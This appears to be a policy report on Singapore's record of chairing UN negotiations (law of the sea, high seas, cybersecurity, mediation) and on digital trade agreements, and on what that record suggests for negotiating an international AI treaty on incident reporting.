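In 1975, after six weeks of deadlock, delegations stopped trying to reconcile all their proposals at once and asked the chairmen of the three main committees to prepare a single negotiating text, according to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*. A single negotiating text is a draft, controlled by the chair, that replaces the competing national drafts. A delegation that wants something different has to propose a change to the chair's wording, and the chair makes the change only when enough others agree. From 1977, the conference's senior officers, known as the Collegium, were jointly responsible for the combined text.

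This gives a chair a lot of influence, because most delegations will not fight over wording they can tolerate. But Singapore did not invent the method. None of the three chairmen came from Singapore, and the conference's president at the time was Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka. Koh became president in 1981, after Amerasinghe's death, when the method was six years old.

#### From 140 delegations to four

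Koh's own skill is clearer in a smaller job he did earlier, chairing the group that negotiated how much companies would pay to mine the deep seabed. The conference did not want to create small groups because the delegations left out would suspect an unfair deal, but 140 delegations were too many to bargain over royalties. Koh began with all of them, moved the discussion to about 30 experts, and finished with Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan negotiating for the developing countries against the United States.

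According to his lecture notes, this is acceptable if the chair first asks the full meeting for permission, the regional and interest groups choose their own representatives, and the small group's result goes back to everyone for debate and approval.

The group also used a computer model of mining costs built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. India had proposed that companies pay $60 million per site up front, while the United States wanted no initial fee. The model suggested that such a large payment, years before a mine earned anything, would stop companies from opening one, but that they could afford a smaller fee. Both delegations changed their positions. Koh credited non-governmental organisations with bringing independent experts to meet delegates and helping developing countries close the knowledge gap.

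This may be the conference's most useful episode for anyone drafting AI rules. Negotiators working on a risk threshold would also need a technical tool that neither side controlled, and Singapore's testers have at least begun to build such tools. An AI tool would be harder to trust than a mining model, because much of what matters about a frontier AI system is known only to its developer, whereas outsiders can look up the engineering costs that a mining model uses.

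#### The last week of April 1982

By August 1980 the conference was close to finishing. Then Ronald Reagan became president, and his government reopened Part XI of the draft, which declared the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and put an international authority in charge of mining them. Álvaro de Soto of Peru, who spoke for the developing countries, complained that the reversal had delayed the conference by a full year.

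The United Nations' *174th Plenary meeting* (1982) records how Koh handled the end of the negotiations. On 23 April he read out a report with his own compromise proposals and asked delegations not to comment until they had studied them. The Soviet and Romanian delegates commented anyway, and he warned that he would rule any further attempts out of order. He then proposed that the conference declare its efforts at general agreement exhausted, which would allow voting to start on 26 April. An American delegate disagreed that they were exhausted and pointed out that the rules required two working days' notice of a vote, and the 23rd was a Friday. Koh replied that Saturday and Sunday would have to count as working days.

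He was very firm, although he later advised other chairs to be neutral, and West Germany objected that talks were still going on. But more than 200 amendments were in circulation, and only the 30 April deadline was forcing sponsors to drop them. Most eventually did. The conference voted on a few amendments and rejected them all.

On the last morning, de Soto said the developing countries would accept the final proposals, some of which went further than they liked, if everyone adopted the convention by consensus. He asked whether anybody objected. According to the United Nations' *181st Plenary meeting* (1982), Koh then read out a letter from the head of the American delegation requesting a recorded vote. Canada made a last attempt to revive a compromise from a group of 11 countries. Koh said he wished the Americans and others had been more favourable to it a few weeks earlier, when he had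 tried and failed to start talks on it.

The vote was 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela voted against, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Report on the Participation by the IOC Representative in the Eleventh Session* (1982). Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among those that abstained. China was in neither group, so it probably voted in favour, although six of the 157 states at the session did not vote. China signed the convention on the day it opened for signature that December.

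Koh told Multinational Monitor that he was "surprised and disappointed" by the American decision (*Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N*, 1982). He had reason to think he had met the practical objections. Companies that had already spent money on exploration would get exclusive rights to explore their sites, and later an automatic right to a mining contract. In *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* (1983), Koh argued that the convention's limits on production might look ideologically obnoxious but would have no practical effect, because too few companies wanted to mine. He may well have been right about the economics, but the Reagan administration objected to the principle of an international authority controlling minerals, and a chair can't do much to meet that objection by offering better contract terms.

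### The repair took until 1994

Besides staying out of the convention, the United States made a separate arrangement on seabed mining with Britain, France and West Germany in September 1982. The United Nations' *183rd Plenary meeting* (1982) records other delegations' objections when the conference met that month. Most other industrial countries would not ratify the convention either. There were enough developing countries to bring it into force without them, but the seabed authority would then have had few members with the money or technology to mine.

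The UN Secretary-General's office began informal consultations in 1990, which led to a new agreement in July 1994. The agreement addressed American complaints by removing the production limits and the duty to transfer mining technology, and by guaranteeing the world's largest economy a seat on the authority's council. The convention came into force that November, and most industrial countries joined. Bill Clinton sent the convention to the Senate, which has still not consented. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, outside the treaty.

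Koh's conference produced a text that most of the world accepts, and the United States follows most of the provisions that do not concern the seabed. But industrial countries could not accept the seabed rules until twelve years later, after a diplomatic effort that Singapore did not lead. Even after the text was rewritten largely to suit the Americans, it did not win the two-thirds support it needed in the Senate.

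A package deal can get a state to accept a clause it never wanted, but the state may object again when someone invokes the clause. Koh counted compulsory dispute settlement among the convention's achievements, though Chinese delegates had opposed it since at least 1976. China accepted the package anyway and ratified the convention in 1996. When the Philippines used the dispute procedure over the South China Sea, China refused to take part and rejected the 2016 ruling. In an AI treaty, inspections would probably be the clause most likely to cause this problem.

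### Rena Lee and the High Seas Treaty

The High Seas Treaty protects marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. It covers protected areas, environmental assessments, help for poorer countries, and the sharing of benefits from marine genetic resources (genes and compounds from sea creatures that could be used in drugs, for example). UN members began discussing the subject in 2004 and opened formal negotiations in 2018, with Lee as president.

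She also worked from a single text. She first circulated an informal aid to negotiations, then a full draft in 2019, which she revised between sessions. Facilitators from other countries ran the discussions on each subject, so she did not have to defend every paragraph herself.

The fifth session, in August 2022, was supposed to be the last, but it ended without agreement. Lee told delegates that there was support in the room for suspending the session, according to Deccan Herald's *United Nations' session on high seas biodiversity ends without agreement*. Suspending the session instead of closing it was a small procedural choice, but it mattered because delegates could resume with the same officers and the text as they had left it, and no government got a natural opening to start again from its original position.

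Delegates came back on 20 February 2023. They had not finished the text by the 3 March deadline, so they stayed through the night and most of the next day. Maritime Professionals' *The ship has reached the shore* reports nearly 36 hours of non-stop negotiations, and Ghosh (2023), in *Long-sought high seas treaty by UN members a landmark win for oceans*, reports almost 40. As part of the compromise on genetic resources, developed countries would pay into a fund every year, whether or not anyone had yet made money from a discovery.

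Lee announced the agreement at 9:30 that evening. Mothership's *S'porean Amb. Rena Lee presides over conclusion of United Nations marine treaty* (2023) reported that the wording could no longer be significantly altered. Lawyers still had to check it, and translators had to produce it in the UN's six official languages. Fixing the text that night mattered because formal adoption was more than three months away, and delegates often have second thoughts once they have slept and spoken to their ministries. The conference adopted the treaty by consensus on 19 June, though Russia dissociated itself from the result.

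The United States and China both signed the treaty on 20 September 2023, the first day it was open for signature. It needed ratification by any 60 states, reached that number two years later and took effect on 17 January 2026. By then, China had ratified it but the United States had not.

This is the strongest of the three records, since it produced a binding treaty that was in force within three years of the final session. It is less useful as evidence about bridging the US–China rivalry, because that rivalry did not hold up the talks. The main dispute was between richer and poorer countries over who would profit from marine genes, and in 2022 a Chinese delegate was still attacking the West for being unwilling to share. The treaty also placed few demands on either country's armed forces, since its rules do not apply to warships.

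### Burhan Gafoor and the rivals in cyberspace

Cybersecurity is much closer to AI. The same powers dominate both fields, private companies own most of the systems, and governments keep their own capabilities secret.

The UN has discussed ICT security since 1998, mostly through small groups of government experts. In 2017 one of these groups failed to reach consensus and the process split in two, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security Existing and potential threats* (2026). The United States backed another expert group, while Russia backed a working group open to every UN member. Both groups issued consensus reports in 2021. A second open working group then began a five-year mandate, chaired by Gafoor, who was Singapore's ambassador to the UN.

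Gafoor got all the members to agree on three annual progress reports, each of which built on the one before. A state that wanted to reopen a settled point in the fourth year would have had to go back on its earlier agreement. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security Cross sectional analysis conclusions* (2026) found that delegations spent the early sessions mainly reaffirming what previous groups had said and moved to specific proposals later.

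He also controlled the text of the final report. He issued a zero draft and then a revised version as the basis for the last session in July 2025 (CADE, *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*). The day before delegations were due to adopt the report, he wrote to all of them, appealing for the utmost flexibility and telling them that the future of the UN's work on the subject was in their hands (Gafoor, 2025). At the closing meeting he called the text a "finely balanced package" that could take surgical changes but not extensive ones, Digital Watch reported. Several delegations said they were disappointed with parts of it, but none blocked it.

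His best argument was probably that the group's mandate was about to end. Without a report, the members would have had no agreed successor to the group and would likely have gone back to two rival processes. AI negotiations have no comparable deadline.

#### What the group left behind

The group created a directory of contact points, which more than 115 states had joined by its last session. Each state names a diplomat and a technical official whom other states can contact when a serious cyber incident crosses a border. The UN's disarmament office runs the directory and sends test messages to check whether the contacts respond. The group also produced a standard template for these communications, so that the recipient knows what the sender is asking for.

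The second was a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which replaced the series of temporary groups. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) called the agreement on how the forum would work perhaps the group's most significant innovation.

None of this obliges a state to stop hacking. The norms are voluntary, and a state that ignores a message from a contact point breaks no treaty. UN members had already endorsed a norm against damaging each other's critical infrastructure. During Gafoor's chairmanship, American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of infiltrating American water, energy and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis, which Beijing denied. Both countries still joined the consensus, which reflects well on Gafoor's chairing but also suggests that the consensus required little of them.

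The American position is still partly encouraging, because the Trump administration joined the consensus in July 2025, months before it voted against further UN talks on military AI. It was evidently willing to accept a UN forum on a sensitive technology when the forum had no power over it.

### Person, foreign service or procedure?

Much of the credit belongs to UN procedure. The law of the sea conference was already using the consensus rule, the package deal and the single negotiating text before Koh became president, and chairs from many countries use them. Jürg Lauber of Switzerland, who chaired the first open working group on cyber security, also ended with a consensus report, despite the pandemic. Koh's list of influential figures at his conference includes a Norwegian, a Mexican and a Fijian.

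The individual chairs mostly added judgement about timing. Koh knew when a group was ready to be made smaller and when further talk would only undo what delegates had settled, and Lee knew when to stop a failing session. This judgement doesn't pass automatically from one Singaporean to another, or even from one job to the next. Koh's colleagues assured him that chairing the preparations for the 1992 Earth Summit would be easy after the law of the sea negotiations, but he found that "It was not easy at all."

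Singapore's foreign service contributed continuity. According to the Centre for Liveable Cities' *Collaboration on a Historic Multinational Agreement to Protect Marine Biodiversity*, Lee was Singapore's ambassador for oceans and law of the sea issues from 2018 to 2023, a term that covered the whole formal negotiation. Gafoor chaired his group from beginning to end. Many foreign ministries move their diplomats every three or four years, and a small ministry gives up a lot when it keeps a senior person on one subject for five. If Singapore wants to offer a chair for AI talks, the most useful thing it could do is choose someone now and keep them in the role.

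These three cases are all successes, which people remember more than failures, so they probably overstate how well Singaporean chairs do on average. They do show that delegations with sharply opposed interests have repeatedly trusted a Singaporean with the negotiating text.

Koh's advice to chairs also limits the roles one Singaporean can play. He told them to stay out of "secret" negotiations and never to be the conduit for any delegation's views, however powerful the delegation. A diplomat who had carried private offers between Washington and Beijing would be badly placed to chair an open conference a few months later, because the other delegations would assume that the real deal was already done. Singapore could fill both roles, but it would need to give them to different people and keep their work somewhat separate.

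### How much carries over to AI?

The law of the sea negotiations covered many issues that countries could trade against each other. A country could give way on straits and gain on fish, and because the interest groups cut across the usual blocs, opponents on one issue often became allies on another. Frontier AI has two dominant states, and most of what they could offer each other lies outside AI, in chips, tariffs and minerals. Bessent and He already handle those subjects together in the trade talks. Any package deal on AI would probably take shape there, where no elected chair controls the text.

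Putting an AI treaty to a vote would not help either. In 1982 the conference could adopt its convention over American opposition and hope that the United States would accept it later, but an AI treaty would need both the United States and China from the start.

The other difference is that AI changes quickly. Nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially in 1982, so the twelve years it took to repair the Law of the Sea Convention did little harm. But ChatGPT did not exist when Gafoor's group first met in 2021, and a definition of a serious AI incident that took nine years to negotiate would describe systems that nobody used any more. The convention is also extremely difficult to amend, as Treves noted. An AI treaty would need to be easier to update, with short articles on what states must do and technical annexes that experts could revise every year. Even then, a new American president could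 reopen the text just before negotiations ended, as Reagan did.

Singapore has had no special role in the UN's AI work so far. Costa Rica and Spain led the 2025 negotiations that set up the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Sweden and Zambia led the 2024 negotiations on the Global Digital Compact.

Negotiators working on AI could copy the cyber directory sooner than any other part of this record. If it were adapted for the hypothetical incident clause, each state would name an AI contact, and the reporting template would cover what the system did, whether it was still running and which networks it had reached. Australia and Germany would then have someone to call, which the planned channel between Washington and Beijing does not give them. Reporting would be voluntary, so the 72-hour deadline would become a request. The Global Mechanism could take up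 the idea without a new treaty or senate approval, but it works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the proposal.

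## What does the Singapore Convention on Mediation show about signatures and ratification?

The Singapore Convention on Mediation is a 2018 United Nations treaty on business disputes. A Singaporean chaired the talks, as in several other UN negotiations. The United States and China both signed the treaty in Singapore on 7 August 2019, the day it opened for signature, but neither had ratified it seven years later.

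### What the treaty does

In mediation, two sides in a dispute negotiate with the help of a neutral person who cannot impose a result. Most legal systems treat a settlement reached this way as an ordinary contract. A company whose opponent breaks the settlement has to start again in court or arbitration, as National Law Review's *The UAE Accedes to the Singapore Convention on Mediation* (2026) explains. The convention obliges courts in member states to enforce the settlement directly.

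Suppose a Singaporean supplier sells $2 million of pumps to a factory owner in Türkiye, who says half of them leak and refuses to pay. With a mediator's help, they agree that the buyer will pay $1.4 million in two instalments and the supplier will replace the faulty pumps. The buyer pays the first instalment and then stops.

Without the treaty, the supplier would have to sue for breach of the settlement after already spending time and money on mediation. Because Türkiye is a member, the supplier can instead take the signed settlement to a Turkish court, with evidence that it came from mediation, such as the mediator's signature. The judge checks that the dispute was commercial and international but does not reconsider whether the pumps leaked. If the buyer sued over the original sale, the supplier could also use the settlement as a defence.

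The buyer can resist enforcement only on grounds listed in the treaty. For example, the court may refuse if one side had no legal capacity to sign the settlement, if the settlement is void, if the mediator seriously misbehaved, or if enforcement would violate Turkish public policy. The treaty does not cover consumer, family, inheritance or employment disputes.

If the buyer kept its money in New York or Shanghai, the treaty would not help the supplier there. But an American or Chinese supplier could use the treaty in the Turkish court, because the drafters did not tie a settlement to a country of origin. They thought that country would be too hard to identify, according to Schnabel's *The Singapore Convention on Mediation* (2018). Companies from countries that have not ratified the treaty can therefore benefit from it abroad, which gives their governments less reason to ratify quickly.

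### An American proposal with a Singaporean chair

Timothy Schnabel proposed and negotiated the treaty for the United States, so he has some interest in stressing the American role, but he supports his account with UN documents and recordings. The United States proposed the treaty in 2014 to UNCITRAL, the UN commission on international trade law, which gave the proposal to a working group. The group seeks consensus instead of voting. Delegations meet for a week or two at a time, and outside organisations can speak. Over three years, 85 states and 35 organisations took part, according to the International Mediation Institute.

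After the first day of discussion in February 2015, the group's Swiss chair doubted that delegations would agree the project was worth pursuing. The European Union saw no need for common rules. UNCITRAL went ahead anyway, and Natalie Morris-Sharma of Singapore chaired all six working sessions, from September 2015 to February 2018. The United States and Israel provided the first draft provisions.

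The group did not decide to write a treaty until its fourth session. On 7 February 2017, after hours of debate, Morris-Sharma asked delegations to keep talking informally over lunch. Two hours later Israel presented a package that several of them had worked out during the break.

| Disagreement | Compromise |
|---|---|
| Whether to say that courts "recognise" a settlement | Leave out the word and describe the effect, which is that a settlement can serve as a complete defence |
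| Overlap with rules on judgments and arbitration | Exclude settlements that are already enforceable as judgments or arbitral awards |
| Whether the treaty should apply automatically | Apply it by default, but let a state require companies to opt in |
| What to do about bad mediators | Let courts refuse enforcement for two types of misconduct |
| Binding treaty or voluntary model law | Write both at the same time |

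Schnabel wrote that no delegation would have chosen the whole package, but several, including the European Union's, endorsed it quickly. When a blizzard cancelled the session two days later, many delegates met anyway to work on the wording. They needed only two more sessions to finish.

Morris-Sharma's timing was good, and delegates appreciated her work. The treaty is named after Singapore because Singapore offered to host the signing ceremony, and Schnabel wrote that delegates also meant the name as thanks to her. He had shown her his article before publishing it, so his account is not entirely independent.

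Singapore did not write the treaty, although the treaty's name gives that impression. Chia (2026), in *AI, sanctions and geopolitics*, a sponsored article featuring Singapore's law ministry, credits the country with a key role in "the negotiations and drafting of the text". This is fair about the negotiations but overstates its part in the drafting. Singapore's delegation argued for a binding treaty and its chair steered the talks, but other governments supplied the proposal, the first provisions and the final package. Similarly, Ghana hosted the signing of a UN treaty on cargo documents in October 2026, but China had proposed that treaty, according to Xinhua's *China, 25 other countries sign UN convention on negotiable cargo documents* (2026).

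The talks are also weak evidence that Singapore can bridge the US–China rivalry, because the two powers were on the same side. In September 2016 both argued for a binding treaty, while the European Union, Russia and others were sceptical. The disagreement Morris-Sharma had to resolve was mostly with Europe, and she only partly succeeded. The EU accepted the compromise, but none of its member states had signed the treaty by May 2026.

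### Sixty signatures, about 25 members

Forty-six states signed the convention at the ceremony in August 2019, according to the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore. The United States and China both signed, even though the two were in a trade war and the US Treasury had labelled China a currency manipulator two days earlier.

The treaty needed only three ratifications to take effect. Fiji, Singapore and Qatar ratified it within eight months, and it came into force on 12 September 2020. Azerbaijan became the 60th signatory in April 2026 (UNCITRAL, *Azerbaijan signs the Singapore Convention on Mediation*, 2026). Uzbekistan became the 24th party that August, and UNCITRAL has since reported that the United Arab Emirates joined, which should bring the total to 25. Some parties, including Japan, joined without having signed.

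Only 16 of the 46 states that signed the convention on the first day had ratified it by September 2026. At the start of that month, UNCITRAL (2026) listed the United States and China as having signed but not ratified. Singapore is the only ASEAN member that has ratified, though five others have signed.

Singapore has promoted the treaty hard. Its law ministry runs an annual Singapore Convention Week, which had more than 5,600 participations in 2025, according to Chia. A survey by a Singaporean research institute found that 87% of lawyers and company counsel considered direct enforceability important when choosing mediation, up from 67% in its previous report. A sponsored article in The Business Times said the institute attributed the increase to the treaty's growing influence. But the survey did not measure how often courts have enforced settlements.

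### Why the two powers have waited

Chinese commentators say that China had to change its law before it could ratify the convention. A new regulation on commercial mediation took effect on 1 May 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China’s Regulations on Commercial Mediation to come into effect 1 May 2026* (2026). CTILS's *New commercial mediation rule bolsters business environment* called the regulation a direct domestic legal basis for ratification.

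That may be too optimistic. The regulation offers three ways to make a settlement enforceable, according to the American dispute-resolution company JAMS. A court can confirm it, the parties can convert it through arbitration, or they can turn it into a notarised debt. Each adds a step the treaty was meant to remove, so Chinese courts may still need separate rules for foreign settlements. Even so, the main obstacle that commentators had named was smaller by May, yet China had still not ratified the treaty four months later.

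The American government does not appear to have publicly explained its delay. One reason may be that few people are pressing for ratification. Schnabel noted that several states, including California and Texas, already treat certain mediated settlements like arbitral awards. The states also largely govern mediation and contract law, so Washington would have to decide how much of the treaty to put into federal law. A technical trade treaty must also compete for the Senate's time with subjects better known to voters.

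The American record on similar treaties suggests that the delay has little to do with Singapore or China. Of the 13 trade-law treaties in UNCITRAL's status table, the United States has joined four and signed seven others without ratifying them, including one from 1978. China has joined two and signed three others without ratifying them. One of those three is a 2022 treaty on court-ordered ship sales named after Beijing, so naming a treaty after a city does not guarantee that even the city's own government will ratify it.

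### The rival organisation in Hong Kong

China moved much faster on a mediation treaty of its own than on the Singapore Convention. On 30 May 2025, almost six years after signing the Singapore Convention, it signed a convention in Hong Kong to create the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed). It ratified the new convention before the organisation opened in October.

China's quick ratification of the Hong Kong treaty shows that its Standing Committee can ratify a mediation treaty within months when Beijing wants the result. Comparing it with the Singapore Convention is slightly unfair to China's legislators, though, because the Hong Kong treaty sets up an organisation that offers mediation, including in disputes between states, and requires much less of Chinese courts. IOMed (2025) reported that China also declared, when it ratified the treaty, that it would not submit its World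 Trade Organization disputes to the new body.

Other countries have also joined quickly. By November 2026, IOMed had 48 signatories and 19 full members, according to The Standard's *IOMed achieves growth in membership and successful mediation cases*. The Singapore treaty had six parties eighteen months after its own signing ceremony, though the pandemic had begun by then. Singapore has not joined IOMed. Joining would be awkward for the United States because in 2020 it imposed sanctions on Teresa Cheng, the former Hong Kong justice secretary who now runs the organisation.

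The two treaties are legally compatible. IOMed supplies mediators, and the Singapore treaty makes the resulting settlements enforceable. Cheng said IOMed had settled a shipping dispute between Chinese and Singaporean parties in one day, according to Xinhua's *IOMed eyes inclusive global mediation ecosystem* (2026). If one side broke that settlement, the other could probably enforce it in Singapore under the Singapore treaty, but could not use the treaty in China.

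Commercially, however, the two cities offer much the same service. Cheng described Hong Kong as a "one-stop shop" for resolving disputes, and Singapore promotes its arbitration centre, mediation centre and commercial court. In August 2026 Singapore also offered to host an investment tribunal that UNCITRAL members are negotiating, with a fund to help poorer countries use it, according to Xinhua's *Singapore bids to host multilateral investment tribunal* (2026). IOMed has attended those negotiations as an observer.

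An AI treaty could face similar competition. China already has its own AI cooperation body, WAICO, and could focus on that while signing but not ratifying a treaty negotiated elsewhere. China could formally join both, as it can in mediation, but officials have limited time and usually spend it on the organisation their leaders created.

### A much easier treaty than one on AI

Neither the United States nor China loses any military advantage when a Turkish court orders a buyer to pay for pumps. The convention also needs no inspections, because an unpaid supplier will bring the evidence to court, whereas AI developers can often hide an incident.

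The mediation treaty can also work with exceptions. It permits two reservations, and eight of the 22 parties in UNCITRAL's May 2026 list had used at least one. One reservation lets a state exclude its own government's settlements, which does little harm when nearly all the disputes are between companies. In the invented clause on reporting AI incidents, the equivalent reservation would exempt government laboratories, including military ones.

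The Singapore Convention can also work with only some countries as members, because each country that joins adds another set of courts where companies can enforce mediated settlements. Three members were therefore enough for it to begin. An AI treaty would do much less without the United States and China.

Some of the convention's drafting methods would transfer well to an AI agreement. The negotiators resolved a dispute over the word "recognition" by describing what courts must do instead. American and Chinese officials do not agree on whether to call their subject "super intelligence". They could likewise define AI systems by their capabilities, such as breaking into a network without human help.

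Negotiators could also write a treaty and a model law together, as the Singapore Convention's negotiators did. A model law on AI incidents would give governments a ready text for requiring companies to report incidents to them, and governments need those reports before they can warn anyone else. Countries could pass it without waiting for the treaty.

Countries drafting an AI treaty should be more careful about who benefits from it. If countries outside the treaty received everything its members reported, they would have little reason to ratify it. Members could send urgent warnings to any country in danger but share detailed follow-up reports only with countries that had ratified.

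Governments sometimes move faster when more is at stake, so the long delay over mediation does not prove that an AI treaty would be equally slow. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles in December 1987, and the Senate approved it less than six months later. The treaty required intrusive inspections, but the president wanted it and most senators agreed.

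## Can digital trade agreements make AI rules binding?

Governments ratify treaties faster when they want the results, and trade agreements offer benefits that their companies want. Singapore has used this incentive to get AI into several of the newer digital economy agreements, which are trade treaties on data and electronic commerce. The agreements bind the governments that join them, but their AI articles mostly require governments only to try to meet the stated goals.

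### The 2020 agreement

Singapore, New Zealand and Chile signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020. The academic article *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade* describes it as the world's first stand-alone digital economy agreement and notes that its founders openly hoped to shape global norms.

The *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, as published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, has 16 modules and covers AI in one short article, 8.2. The article's first two paragraphs only record shared beliefs, such as that aligning national AI frameworks benefits everyone. The other two impose duties on members, who "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible AI. When they adopt such frameworks, they must also try to consider international principles such as transparency and fairness.

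"Shall endeavour" makes this a best-endeavours clause, which obliges a state to try but not to achieve a result. If New Zealand complained that Chile had neglected the article for five years, Chile could probably defeat the complaint by producing one published guideline and the minutes of a seminar.

New Zealand could take that complaint to arbitration. The 2020 text exempts four articles from dispute settlement, including those on data flows and on where companies keep their computers, but not the AI article. The founders could safely leave that article subject to dispute settlement because it gives an arbitrator so little to enforce.

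Other parts of the agreement impose much firmer duties. Each member must outlaw fraud against online shoppers and base its electronic invoicing rules on international standards where those exist. Each must also keep its law on electronic transactions consistent with a 1996 United Nations model law or a related 2005 convention. However, members need only endeavour to adopt a 2017 UN model law.

Honey (2021), in *Enabling Trust, Trade Flows, and Innovation*, noted that many of DEPA's provisions were soft law and asked whether flexibility might be an advantage in a fast-moving area. It probably was for AI, because hardly any country had a law on it in 2020.

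#### What the modules are for

DEPA has no procedure for joining a single module, so a country that wants the AI article has to negotiate entry to the whole agreement. The modules still make it easy for negotiators to copy one subject into another treaty, and people sometimes describe DEPA as a menu.

To join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), a country needs the consent of every existing member. A joint committee of the members agrees the terms by consensus and invites the candidate to accept them. The members then complete their own legal procedures. South Korea became the fourth member in May 2024. Costa Rica applied in December 2022 and became the fifth in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Costa Rica joins digital trade agreement*. Peru finished the main part of its talks in January 2026, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's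 *DEPA text and resources*.

### Singapore's other digital agreements

Singapore later signed digital agreements with Australia, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the European Union. Where they deal with AI, they use much the same language as DEPA.

| Agreement and year signed | What it promises on AI | Verb | Default route for a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPA, 2020 | Promote frameworks for safe and responsible AI | Shall endeavour | DEPA's own arbitration |
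| Australia, 2020 | Share research and industry practice; promote AI frameworks | Shall (cooperation); shall endeavour (frameworks) | The two countries' free trade agreement |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Develop AI frameworks, with reference to international work | Shall endeavour | The two countries' free trade agreement |
| South Korea, 2022 | Promote AI frameworks and share experience | Shall endeavour | The two countries' free trade agreement |
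| European Union, 2025 | Little directly; mainly affects AI through its article on source code | Shall not (demand source code) | Arbitration between governments |

The last column shows only the default, because negotiators can exempt individual articles, as DEPA's founders did. In practice, the default matters less than the verb used in the article. Australia's "shall cooperate" is firmer than "shall endeavour to cooperate", but it doesn't specify how much cooperation is required, and a couple of joint workshops would probably satisfy it.

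Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) found nine trade agreements with provisions devoted to AI, three of which specify a recognised framework. The British–Singaporean agreement is one of the three, citing the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France initiated. An arbitrator could then measure a government's efforts against at least one outside text. The OECD principles also suit a bridge state fairly well, because the United States has endorsed them and China, which is not an OECD member, accepted a version of them at the G20 in 2019.

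Officials have put much of the practical detail in separate documents. Australia and Singapore signed seven memorandums of understanding alongside their agreement, including one on AI, according to the Australian Government (2020). Agencies can revise a memorandum quickly and without parliamentary approval, which suits a technology that changes every few months, but they can also easily neglect it.

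### ASEAN's agreement

ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiation. It is the group's first stand-alone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and will take effect 180 days after signing, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*. That date falls in mid-May 2027, during Singapore's year as ASEAN chair. Thailand chaired the negotiations. In May 2026, Singapore's trade ministry thanked Thailand for doing so and described Singapore's own role as active, according to CNA's *ASEAN set to sign landmark regional digital economy framework agreement* (2026).

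The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement covers AI, but its AI commitments are probably non-binding. Head Topics' *ASEAN Signs Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), a news aggregator's account, lists "protection of source code" but only "cooperation" on emerging technologies such as AI. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong mentioned digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents as early priorities. Countries that are ready can start on a project while others join later. Gan also said that states could make exceptions for privacy, commercial confidentiality or national security, according to UA.News' *ASEAN signs first digital economy agreement*.

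This flexibility helped 11 very different countries agree, but it would weaken a duty to report incidents. A cyberattack by an AI agent could reach the members slowest to implement the duty as quickly as any other, and governments are most likely to invoke confidentiality or national security after such an attack.

### China has applied and the United States has not

China applied to join DEPA in November 2021. Nearly five years later, on 8 September 2026, chief negotiators were still meeting by video to discuss the application, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. South Korea applied weeks before China and joined in less than three years.

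The AI article is unlikely to be the obstacle to China joining DEPA, since China could comply with it immediately. The data rules are harder for China to meet. DEPA's text favours letting companies send data abroad and opposes requiring them to keep computers in a country to do business there, while Chinese law requires some companies to store data in China. In 2020 the founders attached a note that those articles created no new rights or obligations. But in July 2023 they signed a protocol to strengthen key rules, and *DEPA*, an article in the Trade Notes newsletter, included data rules among those they had amended. China therefore seems to be applying to a stricter agreement than the one it first asked to join.

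A bilateral agreement may be quicker. On 20 November 2026, Singapore and China launched negotiations to upgrade their 2009 free trade agreement, with AI cooperation on the agenda (CNA's *Singapore and China kick off talks to upgrade free trade agreement*). Gan expected the work to take one to two years. He said the digital part would explore cooperation on AI applications and governance (CNA's *Singapore-China FTA upgrade, financial cooperation key outcomes of bilateral talks*). The next day, Chinese Premier Li Qiang offered to speed up the talks (Global Times' *China ready to accelerate FTA upgrade talks with Singapore*, 2026).

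If these talks produce an AI chapter, it will probably deal mostly with using AI. When journalists asked which areas were most promising, Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, named robotics, industrial automation, smart manufacturing and healthcare. Wong and Li also discussed a harder subject, the need for international coordination on AI safety, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils green shipping, AI governance initiatives with China* (2026). A clause in which China promised Singapore that it would make its own developers report incidents would be modest but new, and Singapore could then offer Washington the same wording.

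The United States does not appear to have made a comparable treaty commitment to Singapore on AI. The two countries' free trade agreement took effect in 2004, and its electronic commerce chapter mostly covers products such as software and music. American negotiators later took the lead on digital trade rules, but *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade* dates the start of a US retreat to 2021, when the law that gave presidents a fast track for getting trade deals through Congress expired.

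The United States has also stayed out of the largest recent agreement. In March 2026, 66 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to bring an electronic commerce pact into force among themselves because India and others were blocking its adoption by the whole organisation. The United States was not one of the 66 and was still considering the matter, the Greek outlet Insider.gr (2026) reported. China was one of them, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), and Singapore had led the negotiations with Australia and Japan. Singapore can therefore use trade talks to engage China on AI fairly soon, but it has no similar opening with the United States.

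### How "shall endeavour" could become "shall"

DEPA's members have already shown one way to harden a text. Their 2023 protocol took effect in March 2024, less than four years after they signed the original agreement. New Zealand's foreign ministry described its purpose as reinforcing the "legal certainty and enforceability" of key rules for digital exporters, and its description does not mention AI. But members could harden the AI article in the same way. An invented amendment might read:

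> Each Party shall maintain laws that require developers to report serious AI incidents to its government.

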